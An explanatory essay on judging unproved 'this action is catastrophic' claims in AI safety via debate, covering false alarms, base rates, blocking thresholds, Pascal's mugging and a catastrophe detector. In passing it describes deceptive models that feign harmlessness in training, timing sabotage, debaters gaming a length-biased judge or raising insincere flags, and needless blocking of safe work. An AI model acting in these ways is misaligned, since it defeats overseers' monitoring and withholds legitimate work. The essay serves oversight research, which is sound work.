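# Judging unproved danger claims in AI debate: cautious rules, false alarms and how they are exploited

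## Debate, danger claims and the judge's two kinds of error

AI safety via debate is a proposed way to supervise AI systems that know more than the people responsible for them. Two AI systems argue over a question, and a judge who could not have answered it unaided decides which argued better. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the idea at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018) to address a weakness in training from human feedback, which is that people can reward good behaviour only if they recognise it. OpenAI's short public account of the paper, also titled *AI safety via debate* (2018), mentions an agent working in a computer-security environment and another coordinating a large set of industrial robots. A person watching either might not know whether its last action was good. Researchers call the general problem scalable oversight, and debate is one of several proposed answers.

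### The debate game

In its simplest form the game has five steps:

1. Both debaters see the same question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be identical.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and names a winner.
5. The payoff is zero-sum: one debater's gain is the other's loss, so each tries to maximise its own probability of winning.

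The judge needs an instruction for step 4, and Irving and colleagues suggest it could be as simple as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." In their example, two debaters, Alice and Bob, are asked where someone should go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska, and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They continue until one side has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. The judge follows this single line of objections without seeing every consideration for or against either place. The hope is that two strong debaters, each looking for the other's weakest point, will lead the judge to the consideration that settles the question.

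The hope has some mathematical support. The judge's verdict, H, is 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection. To get its answer to question q approved, a lone system needs only some statement x with H(q, x) = 1, and a misleading x may do. With an opponent, the condition becomes ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1, meaning there must be an x that the judge still accepts after every possible reply y. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for all". Irving and colleagues prove that with enough turns and perfect play, a judge capable only of quick checks can settle any problem in PSPACE, which contains the problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory but possibly an astronomical amount of time. They call this only an analogy, since the debaters in the proof have unlimited computing power.

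With real debaters, the method depends on what the paper calls its central claim, that in this game it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, a liar tends to lose, and a model that trains by arguing against copies of itself should become more honest. Irving and colleagues say that whether the claim holds in a given setting is an empirical question, and their own evidence was slight. They tested an image classifier that had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random and 88.9% of the time when an honest and a dishonest debater took turns choosing them, with the liar committed to a false digit beforehand. A known exception to the claim is the obfuscated argument, a long argument with a flaw that neither debater can locate. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) lists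 the absence of such arguments among the assumptions its case for debate needs.

The judge is weaker than the debaters by design, because a judge who could match them would have little need for a debate. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model under a smaller judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, to imitate a future in which each generation of models supervises the next. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) showed non-experts debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 about little-known scientific and technological developments. They arranged for about half of these human judges to start with a false belief about the topic. The human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2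 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Debate helped the human judges but still left them wrong about two times in five, so any rule for handling danger claims has to work with judges who make that many mistakes.

### Verdicts that train and verdicts that stop an action

Irving and colleagues meant the verdict as a training signal. Only the winner's behaviour earns reward, and once training is over the system can stop after step 2 and give its answer without a debate. Beth Barnes, who had run debates between human players while at OpenAI, told Daniel Filan, host of the podcast AXRP, that a single transcript is evidence for the winning answer only if the losing side played reasonably well. The game is valuable for what a model learns from playing it many times.

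A mistaken verdict in training does little harm, up to a point. In the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, one copy of the model, the generator, solves a mathematics problem, and another copy, the critic, argues that the solution is wrong. The judge votes eight times. The generator's reward is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward is the remaining share. If the critic persuades the judge to reject a correct solution in six of the eight votes, the generator earns 0.25 instead of the 1 it deserved, and training moves on to the next problem. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) regard this as the lesser error because rejecting a good answer only withholds reward, whereas endorsing a bad one teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable.

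That holds for occasional mistakes. Buhl and colleagues expect the judge's random errors to cancel out during training and worry only about systematic ones, which a model can learn to exploit. Kenton and colleagues encountered a systematic error in early runs without a word limit. The critiques grew steadily longer, and the critic won on almost every problem because the judge was biased towards length. Under those conditions, a generator would get almost no reward for giving correct answers.

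When a verdict blocks a real action, its effect falls on that action and isn't averaged over many verdicts. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues includes a check of this kind alongside its training scheme. An AI research agent works in a sealed data centre and sends out a paper, which the developers use only if it survives all of n separate debates about whether it is true. Adding debates makes both false and sound papers less likely to pass. If a sound paper passed each debate with probability 0.95, and the debates erred independently, it would pass ten debates in a row only about 60% of the time.

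AI verdicts already stop actions in daily use, though without a debate. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an AI classifier that checks a coding agent's riskier actions before they run and blocks those it judges dangerous. On 10,000 actions from the company's own staff, it blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. On 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions, it let 17% through. Blocking a harmless action is tolerable when the agent gets a nudge and finds another way, as it usually does, so that "a false positive costs a single retry". But some blocked actions have no alternative, and a medical shipment or a security patch may lose most of its value if delayed. If the classifier lets through a harmful action, such as deleting a production database, a retry can't undo the damage.

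Human gatekeepers are not obviously better. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the company slipped one plainly dangerous command into the approval prompts of 1,053 paid testers, and 13.6% refused it. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was testing its own product, and the gap may be smaller among people working on their own projects, who have more to lose. Most people who use AI also have no second system to warn them. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that the overseer at deployment is often one person deciding whether to accept one model's answer. Debate researchers call this arrangement consultancy and use it as the baseline that debate has to beat.

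### The flag and the four outcomes

A debate can be about an action as well as an answer. Irving and colleagues describe debates about "a question or proposed action", and they foresee one debate per action for a system that acts in the world. Here, the proposer is the side that puts forward or defends the action, and the challenger is the side that may object. A flag is a claim by the challenger that the action would be catastrophic, with or without evidence.

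Barnes gave Filan an example in which one copy of a model suggests a plan and describes its good consequences. A second copy, acting as critic, replies that the plan would give the model a great deal of power, and that this is why the first copy suggested it. The judge marks the plan down if the critic can substantiate the charge, and accepts the plan if the critic cannot and the plan otherwise looks good. This is a sensible enough way to give feedback in training. But if the verdict decides whether the plan is carried out, the same rule lets a catastrophic plan go ahead when the critic's warning is true but unproved and the plan otherwise looks good.

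The judge at the gate does one of two things to an action that is one of two things, which makes four outcomes:

| | Judge blocks the action | Judge allows the action |
|---|---|---|
| **Action is catastrophic** | Correct block | Miss |
| **Action is safe** | False alarm | Correct approval |

A false alarm is a mistaken flag, and it leads to a wrongful block only if the judge accepts it. Under a veto rule, a flag alone is enough to block, so every false alarm becomes a wrongful block. A judge who investigates a mistaken flag and overrules it reaches the correct result (the bottom right-hand corner) but spends some time doing so. A miss occurs when the challenger stays silent about a real danger, or when it raises a flag and the judge does not believe it.

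Engineers who build detectors call a false alarm a false positive and a miss a false negative. The debate literature sometimes reverses these terms. Elasky and colleagues, for example, call a judge's endorsement of a wrong answer a false positive, though it is much closer to a miss.

### What a flag is worth as evidence

Three quantities determine how much a judge can learn from a flag. The base rate is the share of all proposed actions that are catastrophic. The false-alarm rate is the share of safe actions that the challenger flags. *A Survey on Security Metrics* (2016) writes it as Pr(A|¬I), the probability of an alarm A given that there is no intrusion I. The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely a flag is when the action is dangerous than when it is safe. A challenger that flags dangerous and safe actions equally often has a likelihood ratio of 1, so its flags give the judge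 no evidence about whether an action is dangerous.

A false-alarm rate of 1% means that 1% of harmless cases set off an alarm, but people tend to misread it as meaning that 1% of alarms are false. Stefan Axelsson, who studied the detection of computer intrusions, explained the mistake with a medical test. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) retells his example. A disease affects one person in 10,000, and the test wrongly gives a positive result for 1% of healthy people. If 10,000 people take the test, about 100 healthy people will test positive, along with at most one who is ill, so nearly all the positive results are false. Focusing on the 1% and forgetting how rare the disease is can be called the base-rate fallacy.

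The fallacy still causes problems even though researchers know about it. The researchers who retell the example were building a detector for malicious computer commands, and they got far more false positives than they expected for this reason. Axelsson concluded in 2000 that intrusion detection needs a low false-alarm rate as well as a high rate of catching real attacks. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) says that more than twenty years later, it is still unclear how low the false-alarm rate must be.

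### Ten thousand actions a day

In an invented deployment with the same base rate as Axelsson's disease, an AI system proposes 10,000 actions a day, exactly one of which is catastrophic. Blocking a safe action counts as a loss of 1 unit, which might stand for an hour of lost work. Allowing the catastrophic action counts as a loss of 1,000 units. Correct blocks and approvals count as no loss. The challenger is honest but imperfect. It flags every dangerous action, but also 5% of the safe ones.

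These figures are assumptions, and some are more generous than others. A false-alarm rate of 5% is plausible, since the quick first filter in Anthropic's auto mode blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and the whole system, which adds a slower second check, blocked 0.4%. The same system let through 17% of dangerous actions, which suggests that a challenger that never overlooks a danger is much less realistic. This assumption simplifies the example, because every unflagged action is then safe and any missed danger is the judge's error. Valuing a catastrophe at 1,000 lost hours is also debatable, and some readers will want a far larger number. The most generous assumption is that debaters are honest, since a debater rewarded for winning may have reason to raise flags it does not believe.

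A dangerous action is always flagged and a safe one is flagged 5% of the time, so the likelihood ratio of a flag is 1.00 / 0.05 = 20. Even with a ratio this high, only one of the roughly 501 flags the judge receives each day is correct, because about 500 of the 9,999 safe actions are flagged too.

Suppose that none of the flags comes with proof. The flag on the catastrophic action then looks like the 500 others, and the judge cannot identify that action by examining them all, because a judge who could do that would not need the challenger. At best, the judge can estimate the probability that a flagged action is dangerous. A block is justified only if that probability is above the blocking threshold, the level above which blocking the action risks less harm than allowing it.

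## What a danger claim has to prove, and what a safety claim has to prove

A judge who cannot check everything an AI system proposes might still hope to prevent catastrophes. This seems easier than establishing the whole truth, for two reasons. Most mistakes are not catastrophic, so the judge can ignore them. And a challenger needs to find only one disastrous consequence to show that an action is dangerous, while a proposer has to rule out every one to show that it is safe.

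### One bad consequence, or none at all

Let Harm(a, c) mean that consequence c follows from action a and is catastrophic. The claim that a is dangerous is then ∃c Harm(a, c), meaning that at least one consequence is catastrophic. The claim that a is safe is the negation, ∀c ¬Harm(a, c), meaning that no consequence is catastrophic. A single example, which logicians call a witness, is enough to prove danger, but proving safety requires ruling out every possible example. Suppose the action is a software update for a hospital, and the challenger points to a line that switches off the ventilator alarms. The judge reads that line, and if the challenger is right, the update is dangerous whatever the rest of it does. The proposer has to rule out harm from every line, so checking 9,999 of 10,000 lines would not be enough to prove the update safe.

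Proving that an AI system is safe can take vastly more work than proving that it is dangerous. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024) gives a simplified example of a system that behaves catastrophically whenever its input, a string of yes-or-no values, satisfies a certain logical formula. Anyone who has such an input can confirm it by putting the values into the formula. Showing that no such input exists can mean trying every combination, and 100 values have 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10³⁰. Computer scientists widely believe that no fast method works for every formula of this kind.

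However, finding a bad input can be as hard as proving that none exists. The asymmetry reduces the judge's work, but the challenger still has to search for the input.

Debate depends on this division of labour. Irving and colleagues illustrate it with Alice's claim about how many prime numbers lie below a huge limit. If Bob thinks her total is wrong, he can make her state a separate count for each half of the range instead of recounting the primes himself. If the total is wrong, at least one of the two counts must be wrong too, so he picks that one and makes her split it again. For a limit of about a billion, some 30 splits reduce the dispute to a single number, and the judge only has to check whether that number is prime. A safety claim could work in the same way, with the proposer claiming that every consequence is harmless and the challenger choosing which one to examine. If the challenger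 is able to find any bad consequence that exists but produces none, the judge has good reason to believe the proposer.

Real actions rarely fit this form neatly, because the proposer can answer the challenger's witness. In the holiday debate, the late passport ruled out Bali until Bob mentioned the two-week passport service. To prove danger, the challenger therefore has to show that some consequence c remains catastrophic against every safeguard r the proposer can name (∃c ∀r). To prove safety, the proposer has to show that every consequence has some safeguard that deals with it (∀c ∃r). The challenger still has fewer cases to work through, but it can no longer complete its proof just by showing one catastrophic consequence.

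A challenger has to show that catastrophe is likely enough to matter, because almost any action has some conceivable route to disaster. Likelihood is harder to prove than the existence of one route. It depends on all the routes together, so there may be no single example that proves it.

### One exposed flaw is enough

Irving and colleagues build the asymmetry into their instructions to the judge. If a debater makes several arguments, the opponent needs to expose a flaw in only one of them. This keeps debates short, because the opponent can attack the weakest argument and ignore the rest. In competitive debates between people, by contrast, judges penalise a team that leaves any argument unanswered.

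A flaw in the argument for an action's safety does not show that the action is dangerous. An engineer may miscalculate the load on a bridge that is strong enough anyway. This hardly matters in training, where the verdict only has to reward the better arguer. But when the rule is used to decide whether an action may go ahead, a judge who treats a mistake by the proposer as proof that the action would be catastrophic will block safe actions.

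The rule can also defeat a true warning. If the challenger gives one sound reason and one bogus reason for thinking a plan is dangerous, the proposer wins by exposing the bogus one, and the plan goes ahead. An honest challenger would do better to present only its best reason. Irving and colleagues also foresee the opposite mistake, in which a judge keeps believing an emotionally convincing point after the opponent has shown that the speaker's other point was misleading. They suspect that people will find the one-flaw rule unintuitive and may need explicit instructions. Judges could easily make this mistake with warnings of catastrophe, which tend to be frightening whether or not they are sound.

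One of their examples suggests how to stop a challenger from changing its objection. Alice disputes a proof thousands of pages long and says that the first mistake is in Lemma 23.8 on page 1729. Because she has named the first mistake, she can't switch to another lemma when Bob defends this one. Under the same rule, a challenger who claims a plan is dangerous would have to name the step where the harm begins, and would lose if that step turned out to be harmless.

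### Warnings that add up weak evidence

Irving and colleagues make an exception for arguments that combine several weak pieces of evidence into a strong case. Many warnings are like this. A plan might require an unusual permission, open an unexplained network connection and leave little time for review, each of which might have an innocent explanation. Under a strict one-flaw rule, the proposer could win by explaining just one of them. So the debaters may have to state their confidence in each point, and an opponent can then attack a weak point only if the speaker has overstated it.

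Suppose a plan has five warning signs, each three times as likely in a dangerous plan as in a safe one. If the signs are independent, the combination is 3⁵ = 243 times as likely in a dangerous plan. Explaining one sign away reduces the figure to 81, which is still strong evidence of danger. But if all five signs have the same innocent cause, such as a rushed deadline, together they are little stronger evidence than one sign, and 243 is far too high. The judge has to notice the shared cause, and Irving and colleagues admit that people often find probabilistic arguments difficult.

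One proposal is to let one debater summarise all the evidence while the other challenges any part of the summary. This works perfectly when the considerations combine in a way as simple as addition. The proposal leaves open whether the method gives the right result in general.

Most danger claims are forecasts, which are harder still to judge. A debater may describe step by step how events will unfold after an action. When each step involves chance, a dishonest debater can pick outcomes that are each plausible but together lead to an absurdly improbable ending. A story of 20 steps, each as likely as a coin landing heads, has a probability of about one in a million, yet it contains no false step for the opponent to expose. The opponent can sometimes point to a quantity that drifts implausibly during the story, but Irving and colleagues doubt that there is always one to find. The opponent could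 instead tell an equally plausible story with a different ending, but a dishonest debater can use the same reply against a reasonable forecast. Irving and colleagues leave this problem open, and until someone solves it, a detailed disaster scenario should count for much less than a line of code that anyone can read.

### When single errors are tolerable

How much proof the judge needs also depends on how much harm a wrong verdict can do. *Low stakes alignment* (Christiano, 2021) defines a situation as low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions. They care only about average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to gather new data and retrain the system. In a high-stakes situation, one or a few decisions can do unacceptable harm.

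Christiano gives a formal version. Let ρ be the largest difference that any one decision can make to the total outcome, and let k be the number of decisions made before the system can learn from what it has done. Over T decisions, the goal is to come within O(ρk√T), some fixed multiple of ρk√T, of what an aligned system would have achieved. The average shortfall per decision is then of order ρk/√T, so making a hundred times as many decisions cuts it to a tenth. This can be proved only under conditions that neural networks don't meet, though Christiano gives informal reasons to expect something similar from them. It is useful only if ρk, the damage possible before retraining, is small compared with everything at stake, so it doesn't help when one decision can destroy everything.

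The invented deployment with 10,000 actions a day is milder than the word "catastrophic" suggests. If each safe action is worth 1 unit, the same as the loss from blocking it, a day's work is worth about 10,000 units, and the catastrophic action destroys 1,000 of them. A company could survive losing a tenth of every day's output while it retrained the system, but it probably could not survive an action that destroyed a billion units. Christiano also requires that AI systems be unable to corrupt their own training quickly or take control of resources from people, so an action that did either would be high-stakes even if it caused no loss that day.

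A low-stakes setting can still be unsafe. Christiano describes a world with so many safeguards that every big change has to happen in small pieces over thousands of days. Things could go badly wrong there if people understood none of the pieces. A challenger in such a world might never find an action worth flagging.

The safety case sketch by Buhl and colleagues, written mostly at the UK AI Security Institute, relies on a low-stakes setting. It has four main claims:

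1. Training has taught the system to play the debate game well.
2. A system that plays the game well gives wrong answers in only a small share of cases.
3. That share stays below some level ε during use, because the developers keep training the system.
4. An error rate of ε is too low to cause an unacceptable outcome.

The last claim depends on Z, the smallest number of bad actions that would together do unacceptable harm. Buhl and colleagues can't tell which errors the judge will miss, so they assume that every error is as harmful as possible. To make Z large, they have the developers limit each run of the research agent to a fixed period, perhaps 12 hours, and then reset its data centre so that sabotage can't build up from one run to the next.

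Suppose a run contains 1,000 actions and ε is 0.1%, so that the average run has one bad action. If bad actions occur independently, sabotage that requires ten of them will succeed in about one run in ten million, while sabotage that requires only one will succeed in 63% of runs. Independence is a generous assumption if the system might save its bad actions for the right moment. Without that assumption, sabotage that requires ten bad actions could succeed in as many as one run in ten, even though the average is still one bad action per run.

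In a high-stakes setting, a few bad actions are enough to cause a catastrophe, and Buhl and colleagues accept that claim 4 then fails by definition. Claim 3 fails too, because training after an error can't help if the error has already done the damage. Developers would instead need to know in advance that the system's good behavior didn't depend on its being in training. Buhl and colleagues see two ways the argument might be extended. Debates could examine several candidate actions before the system takes any of them, and human judges may be less likely to miss the most severe errors. They are far from confident about either, and they do not think that current techniques support a strong argument even for low stakes. The sketch therefore offers little help in deciding whether to believe a flag, which by definition concerns an action that would be catastrophic on its own.

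### The Alignment Research Center's catastrophe detector

Christiano divided alignment roughly into low stakes and "handling catastrophes", and he began with low stakes because he did not quite know how to formulate the other part. We therefore shouldn't assume that catastrophes are the easy part. The Alignment Research Center returned to them in 2024 with a thought experiment about an AI engineering assistant that suggests an action for a given project, and a detector that reports whether the action would cause large-scale harm. "Catastrophic" here means something that must never happen, such as the destruction of all life on Earth, and doesn't include a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian.

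The Center requires the detector to have a reasonable chance of catching everything M produces that people would consider a catastrophe. It must also be possible to find a useful M that almost never triggers the detector. These requirements rule out detectors that never raise an alarm and detectors that always do.

A detector's chance of catching a catastrophe can be surprisingly small and still be reasonable, because the detector is meant to help distinguish deceptive models from benign ones. A deceptive model pretends to be harmless during training so that it can do harm later, but it will occasionally misjudge whether it is in training and attempt a catastrophe too early. A benign model practically never does this, since catastrophic actions are too complicated to take by accident. Suppose a deceptive model slips once in a billion inputs, and the detector catches one slip in a thousand.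 The model then has a 10⁻¹² chance of triggering the detector on each input. If a benign model's chance is far lower, the two are still distinguishable.

No one would ever see such an event by running tests, so the Center hopes to calculate its probability from the structure of the model. Suppose C raises an alarm only when an action scores too high on all 20 features. If actions score too high on each feature one time in 100, independently of the others, the probability of an alarm is (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰.

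A low detection rate is less reassuring for a judge who decides which actions to allow, because a judge who catches one catastrophe in a thousand lets the other 999 happen. The Center intended its detector for use in training and assumed that running it on every action afterward would cost too much.

Its default plan for building C is to have a weaker but trusted AI system examine what M suggests. The weaker system could have more time to think, question M about each part of the action, and run its own experiments. It could also be conservative and flag any part that it did not understand. This reverses the burden of proof, because M has to make its actions understandable before they can pass, and the weaker system no longer needs to prove harm to flag them.

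The Center describes two ways in which such a detector could fail:

- **Some catastrophes may be invisible to it.** A small chance of detection is enough, but a zero chance is not. If M knows of catastrophic actions that the weaker system can never recognise, it can take those and look benign.
- **Some harmless actions may set it off.** Image classifiers make bizarre mistakes on certain unusual pictures, and the weaker system may have similar blind spots. If benign models trigger false alarms more often than deceptive ones slip up, the alarms no longer reveal which model is which.

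With the numbers above, the second failure, a false alarm from a benign model, would have to happen on fewer than one in a trillion inputs. Otherwise the deceptive model's signal would be lost among the false alarms. The classifier in Anthropic's auto mode, which has a different job, blocked about one harmless action in 250.

### Progress since 2024

The Center acknowledged that it did not know how to build a detector with both properties. It had not made this a priority because it thought it was more likely to fail at estimating tiny probabilities. Work on estimation has since advanced further than work on the detector.

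In the talk *Low probability estimation* (2025), Jacob Hilton, who works at the Center, presents the calculation as a purely formal problem. Hilton acknowledged that solving it would still leave open how to define the catastrophic event. David Matolcsi, a former member of the group, doubts that even the formal problem can be solved in the form the Center needs. In *Low Probability Estimation* (2025), Matolcsi points out that the Center's method had so far done worse than importance sampling, a standard technique that tests unusual cases more often and then corrects for this. In 2026, someone who had returned to the Center replied under another post in Matolcsi's series *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* that the Center now had much clearer answers to most of the questions that post raised, and described those answers as bolder and possibly no more comforting.

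The clearest account of the current position is the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), which gives one researcher's own views. The Center can now estimate the average output of one simple kind of neural network more efficiently than random sampling can, at least when averaged over random weights. The researcher thinks the most neglected part of the agenda is deciding what behaviour to reward or punish, including what counts as a catastrophe. The Center had hoped to strengthen an imperfect detector by working out whether an action looked benign because it was benign or because the AI model had chosen it to look that way. That work is "mostly on the back burner", and nobody has yet turned the idea into a precise mathematical conjecture. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), by Angell, Singhal and colleagues, proposes a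 way to measure how often language models produce rare harmful outputs.

### Dangers that nobody can show to the judge

The exists/for-all asymmetry holds when the challenger can find the harmful consequence and the judge can recognise it. The ventilator alarms meet both conditions, but many of the dangers that most worry researchers do not.

Matolcsi repeats an old example of Christiano's in which an AI system behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a very large number that nobody has yet factored, and then stages a coup. Anyone given the factors could check them by multiplication, but until they are known, no tester can produce the input that triggers the coup. A challenger that somehow knew of the plan could report it but couldn't demonstrate it, so its true warning would look like any other unproved warning.

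In other cases, the challenger can find the danger but can't make the judge see it. Irving and colleagues worry about arguments that depend on concepts the judge doesn't understand and nobody can reduce to mechanical steps. An obfuscated argument can hide a danger from the debaters as well. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano argues that current methods of preventing malicious behaviour eventually break down when people cannot recognise it even after someone points it out. People may then be unable to tell AI assistants that have identified a real threat from those that are "crying wolf". He puts the chance that existing methods for alignment and control fail before AI becomes broadly superhuman at 20–30%.

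When danger is hard to prove, a judge can ask for less proof and block any action that the challenger calls dangerous or that nobody can explain. This rule catches dangers that the challenger can't demonstrate, but it also has a high false-alarm rate because it blocks safe actions that are merely unfamiliar. A more capable proposer will suggest more of those.

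## The probability of danger at which blocking pays

The blocking threshold depends only on how much each kind of error costs. Let F be the cost of blocking a safe action and M the cost of a miss, and suppose the judge thinks an action has probability p of being catastrophic. Blocking it wastes F if it is safe, which is an expected loss of (1 − p)F. Allowing it costs M if it is catastrophic, which is an expected loss of pM. Blocking is the better choice when pM > (1 − p)F. Adding pF to both sides gives p(F + M) > F, and so

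p > F / (F + M).

In the invented deployment, F is 1 unit and M is 1,000, so the threshold is 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. The judge should therefore block an action that is 99.8% likely to be safe, because its 0.2% chance of being dangerous is above the threshold.

Doctors face the same choice when they decide whether to treat a patient who may not be ill. *Decision curve analysis revisited* derives the same threshold, L/(L + P), where L is the loss from treating a healthy person and P is the gain from treating a sick one. The formula can also be used to work out how someone weighs the two errors from the threshold they choose. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were 20% or more. His threshold implies that he considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. By the same arithmetic,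 a judge who blocks only when danger is more likely than not is acting as if a catastrophe were no worse than a wrongful block.

### What belongs in F and M

F and M each measure the difference between two outcomes for the same action. *The threshold model revisited* sets out a classic medical model by Pauker and Kassirer that gives each of the four outcomes its own value. Here, F is how much better it is to allow a safe action than to block it, and M is how much better it is to block a catastrophic action than to allow it. If an act of sabotage would waste 1,000 hours if allowed, but blocking it still leaves 200 hours of cleaning up, M is only 800 hours.

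In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001), the computer scientist Charles Elkan warns that people often measure the costs of different errors from different baselines. Elkan's example is a bank deciding whether to approve a card payment of x dollars. Approving a fraudulent payment loses x, and approving a legitimate one earns 2% of x. Refusing a legitimate payment annoys the customer, at a cost of $20, while refusing a fraudulent one is worth $20 because it may prevent further fraud. Refusing a legitimate payment therefore leaves the bank F = 20 + 0.02x dollars worse off than approving it, and approving a fraudulent one leaves it M = 20 + x dollars worse off than refusing it. The bank should refuse a $100 payment if the probability of fraud is above about 15%, and a $10,000 payment if it is above about 2%, so it can be right to refuse a large payment that is very probably legitimate.

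The bank's threshold never falls below about 2%, however large the payment, because approving a larger legitimate payment is also worth more. The threshold approaches zero only if M grows and F doesn't grow in proportion. That can easily happen in a debate, where a challenger can describe ever larger disasters while a wrongful block still wastes only an hour. But some of the actions that could do the most harm are also the most harmful to block wrongly, such as an urgent repair to a power grid. A judge who counts every wrongful block as one lost hour will block too many of these actions.

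### From a flag to a probability

Before the challenger speaks, the judge knows only the base rate, which puts the probability that an action is catastrophic at 0.01%. This is a tenth of the threshold, so the judge should allow the action. Under Bayes' rule, the odds of danger after new evidence are the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. The odds start at 1 to 9,999. A flag from the honest challenger has a likelihood ratio of 20, so it raises the odds to 20 to 9,999, which is a probability of 20/10,019, or about 0.2%.

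This probability is twice the threshold, so the judge should block the action. The rule is worth using even though the judge is wrong about 500 of the 501 actions it blocks each day, because the 500 wrongful blocks together lose 500 units and the one correct block saves 1,000.

Blocking every flagged action stops paying if the challenger flags too many safe ones:

| Judge's rule | Safe actions blocked per day | Catastrophes allowed per day | Loss per day |
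|---|---|---|---|
| Allow everything | 0 | 1 | 1,000 |
| Block flagged actions, false-alarm rate 5% | 500 | 0 | 500 |
| Block flagged actions, false-alarm rate 10% | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Block flagged actions, false-alarm rate 20% | 2,000 | 0 | 2,000 |
| Block everything | 9,999 | 0 | 9,999 |

Blocking flagged actions breaks even at a false-alarm rate of about 10%, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 10. Above that rate, the judge does better to ignore the flags and accept one catastrophe a day. This assumes that the challenger flags the same actions whatever the judge does, but a debater that benefits from blocks has a reason to change what it flags.

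In general, a flag justifies a block if its likelihood ratio is greater than F/M divided by the prior odds of danger. The honest challenger's ratio is only twice this threshold, so fairly small errors in the other numbers would reverse the verdict. The flag would need a ratio of 25 if the loss from a catastrophe were 400 units instead of 1,000, or 30 if only one action in 30,000 were catastrophic. Elkan proves a formula for correcting a probability when only the base rate changes. In a deployment with one catastrophe in 100,000 actions, the same flag from the same challenger would mean a 0.02% probability of danger, and the judge should let the action through. A judge therefore can't reuse a rule from one deployment in another without estimating the rates again.

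The challenger's own misses matter too. Suppose it had the error rates of Anthropic's auto mode classifier, 0.4% for false alarms and 17% for misses. It would then raise about 40 false alarms a day and overlook the catastrophic action on about one day in six. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* combines the two kinds of error in a measure called net benefit:

net benefit = (true positives / n) − (false positives / n) × t / (1 − t),

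where n is the number of cases and t is the threshold. In the example, t/(1 − t) is 1/1,000, so a thousand false alarms cancel out one prevented catastrophe. Per 10,000 actions, the challenger that never overlooks a danger scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The one with Anthropic's error rates scores 0.83 − 0.04 = 0.79. At these stakes, the challenger that misses some dangers is the better one, because it raises so few false alarms. With a larger M, the ranking would reverse.

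### When the challenger names the stakes

So far M has been fixed at 1,000. If the challenger can set M by saying how bad the catastrophe would be, it can justify a block without giving any evidence, because for any p above zero, blocking is the better choice once M is greater than F(1 − p)/p. A judge who thinks a warning has one chance in a trillion of being true should still block if the harm would be more than a trillion hours of work, and the challenger can claim a harm that large.

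Under the formula, if M is large enough, the judge should block every action, flagged or not. If the challenger has the error rates of Anthropic's classifier, an action without a flag still has about one chance in 59,000 of being catastrophic, so the judge should block everything when M is above 59,000 units.

Philosophers know this problem as Pascal's mugging. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging* (2007) imagines a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use magic powers to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. In this notation, 3↑↑↑3 is already a tower of exponents with about 7.6 trillion 3s in it, and the threat uses one more arrow. Yudkowsky was considering an AI system that gives higher probabilities to hypotheses with shorter descriptions. A few symbols can describe a gigantic number, so the harm in a threat can grow far faster than its probability shrinks. A machine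 that strictly multiplied probabilities by stakes would pay the stranger, even though a person would laugh at the threat. Yudkowsky offered no solution. One reader commented that anybody could control such an agent with a few unfounded claims about big enough numbers, and that others would do the same once word got around.

Nick Bostrom's *Pascal's mugging* (2009) presents the problem as a dialogue in which the order of the moves matters. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back more money tomorrow. Pascal replies that the larger the promise, the less he believes it. The mugger then claims magic powers and asks how likely he is to keep any promise, however extravagant. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion. After hearing this, the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days for the wallet, which is worth one happy day. The expected gain is nearly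 100 days, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

A debater is unlikely to claim magic powers, but it can make a Pascal's mugging argument without them. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger in a pub asks for a pint, citing plausible facts about the long-term future and the tiny chance that an everyday action will affect it. A challenger could make a similar argument about almost any software update.

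Not every warning of extinction is a mugging, though. In *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), Yudkowsky regrets that people came to use the term for any high-stakes proposal, since high stakes don't make a probability low. A warning resembles a mugging when the size of the claimed harm has to make up for missing evidence.

### Limits on what a claim of vast harm can do

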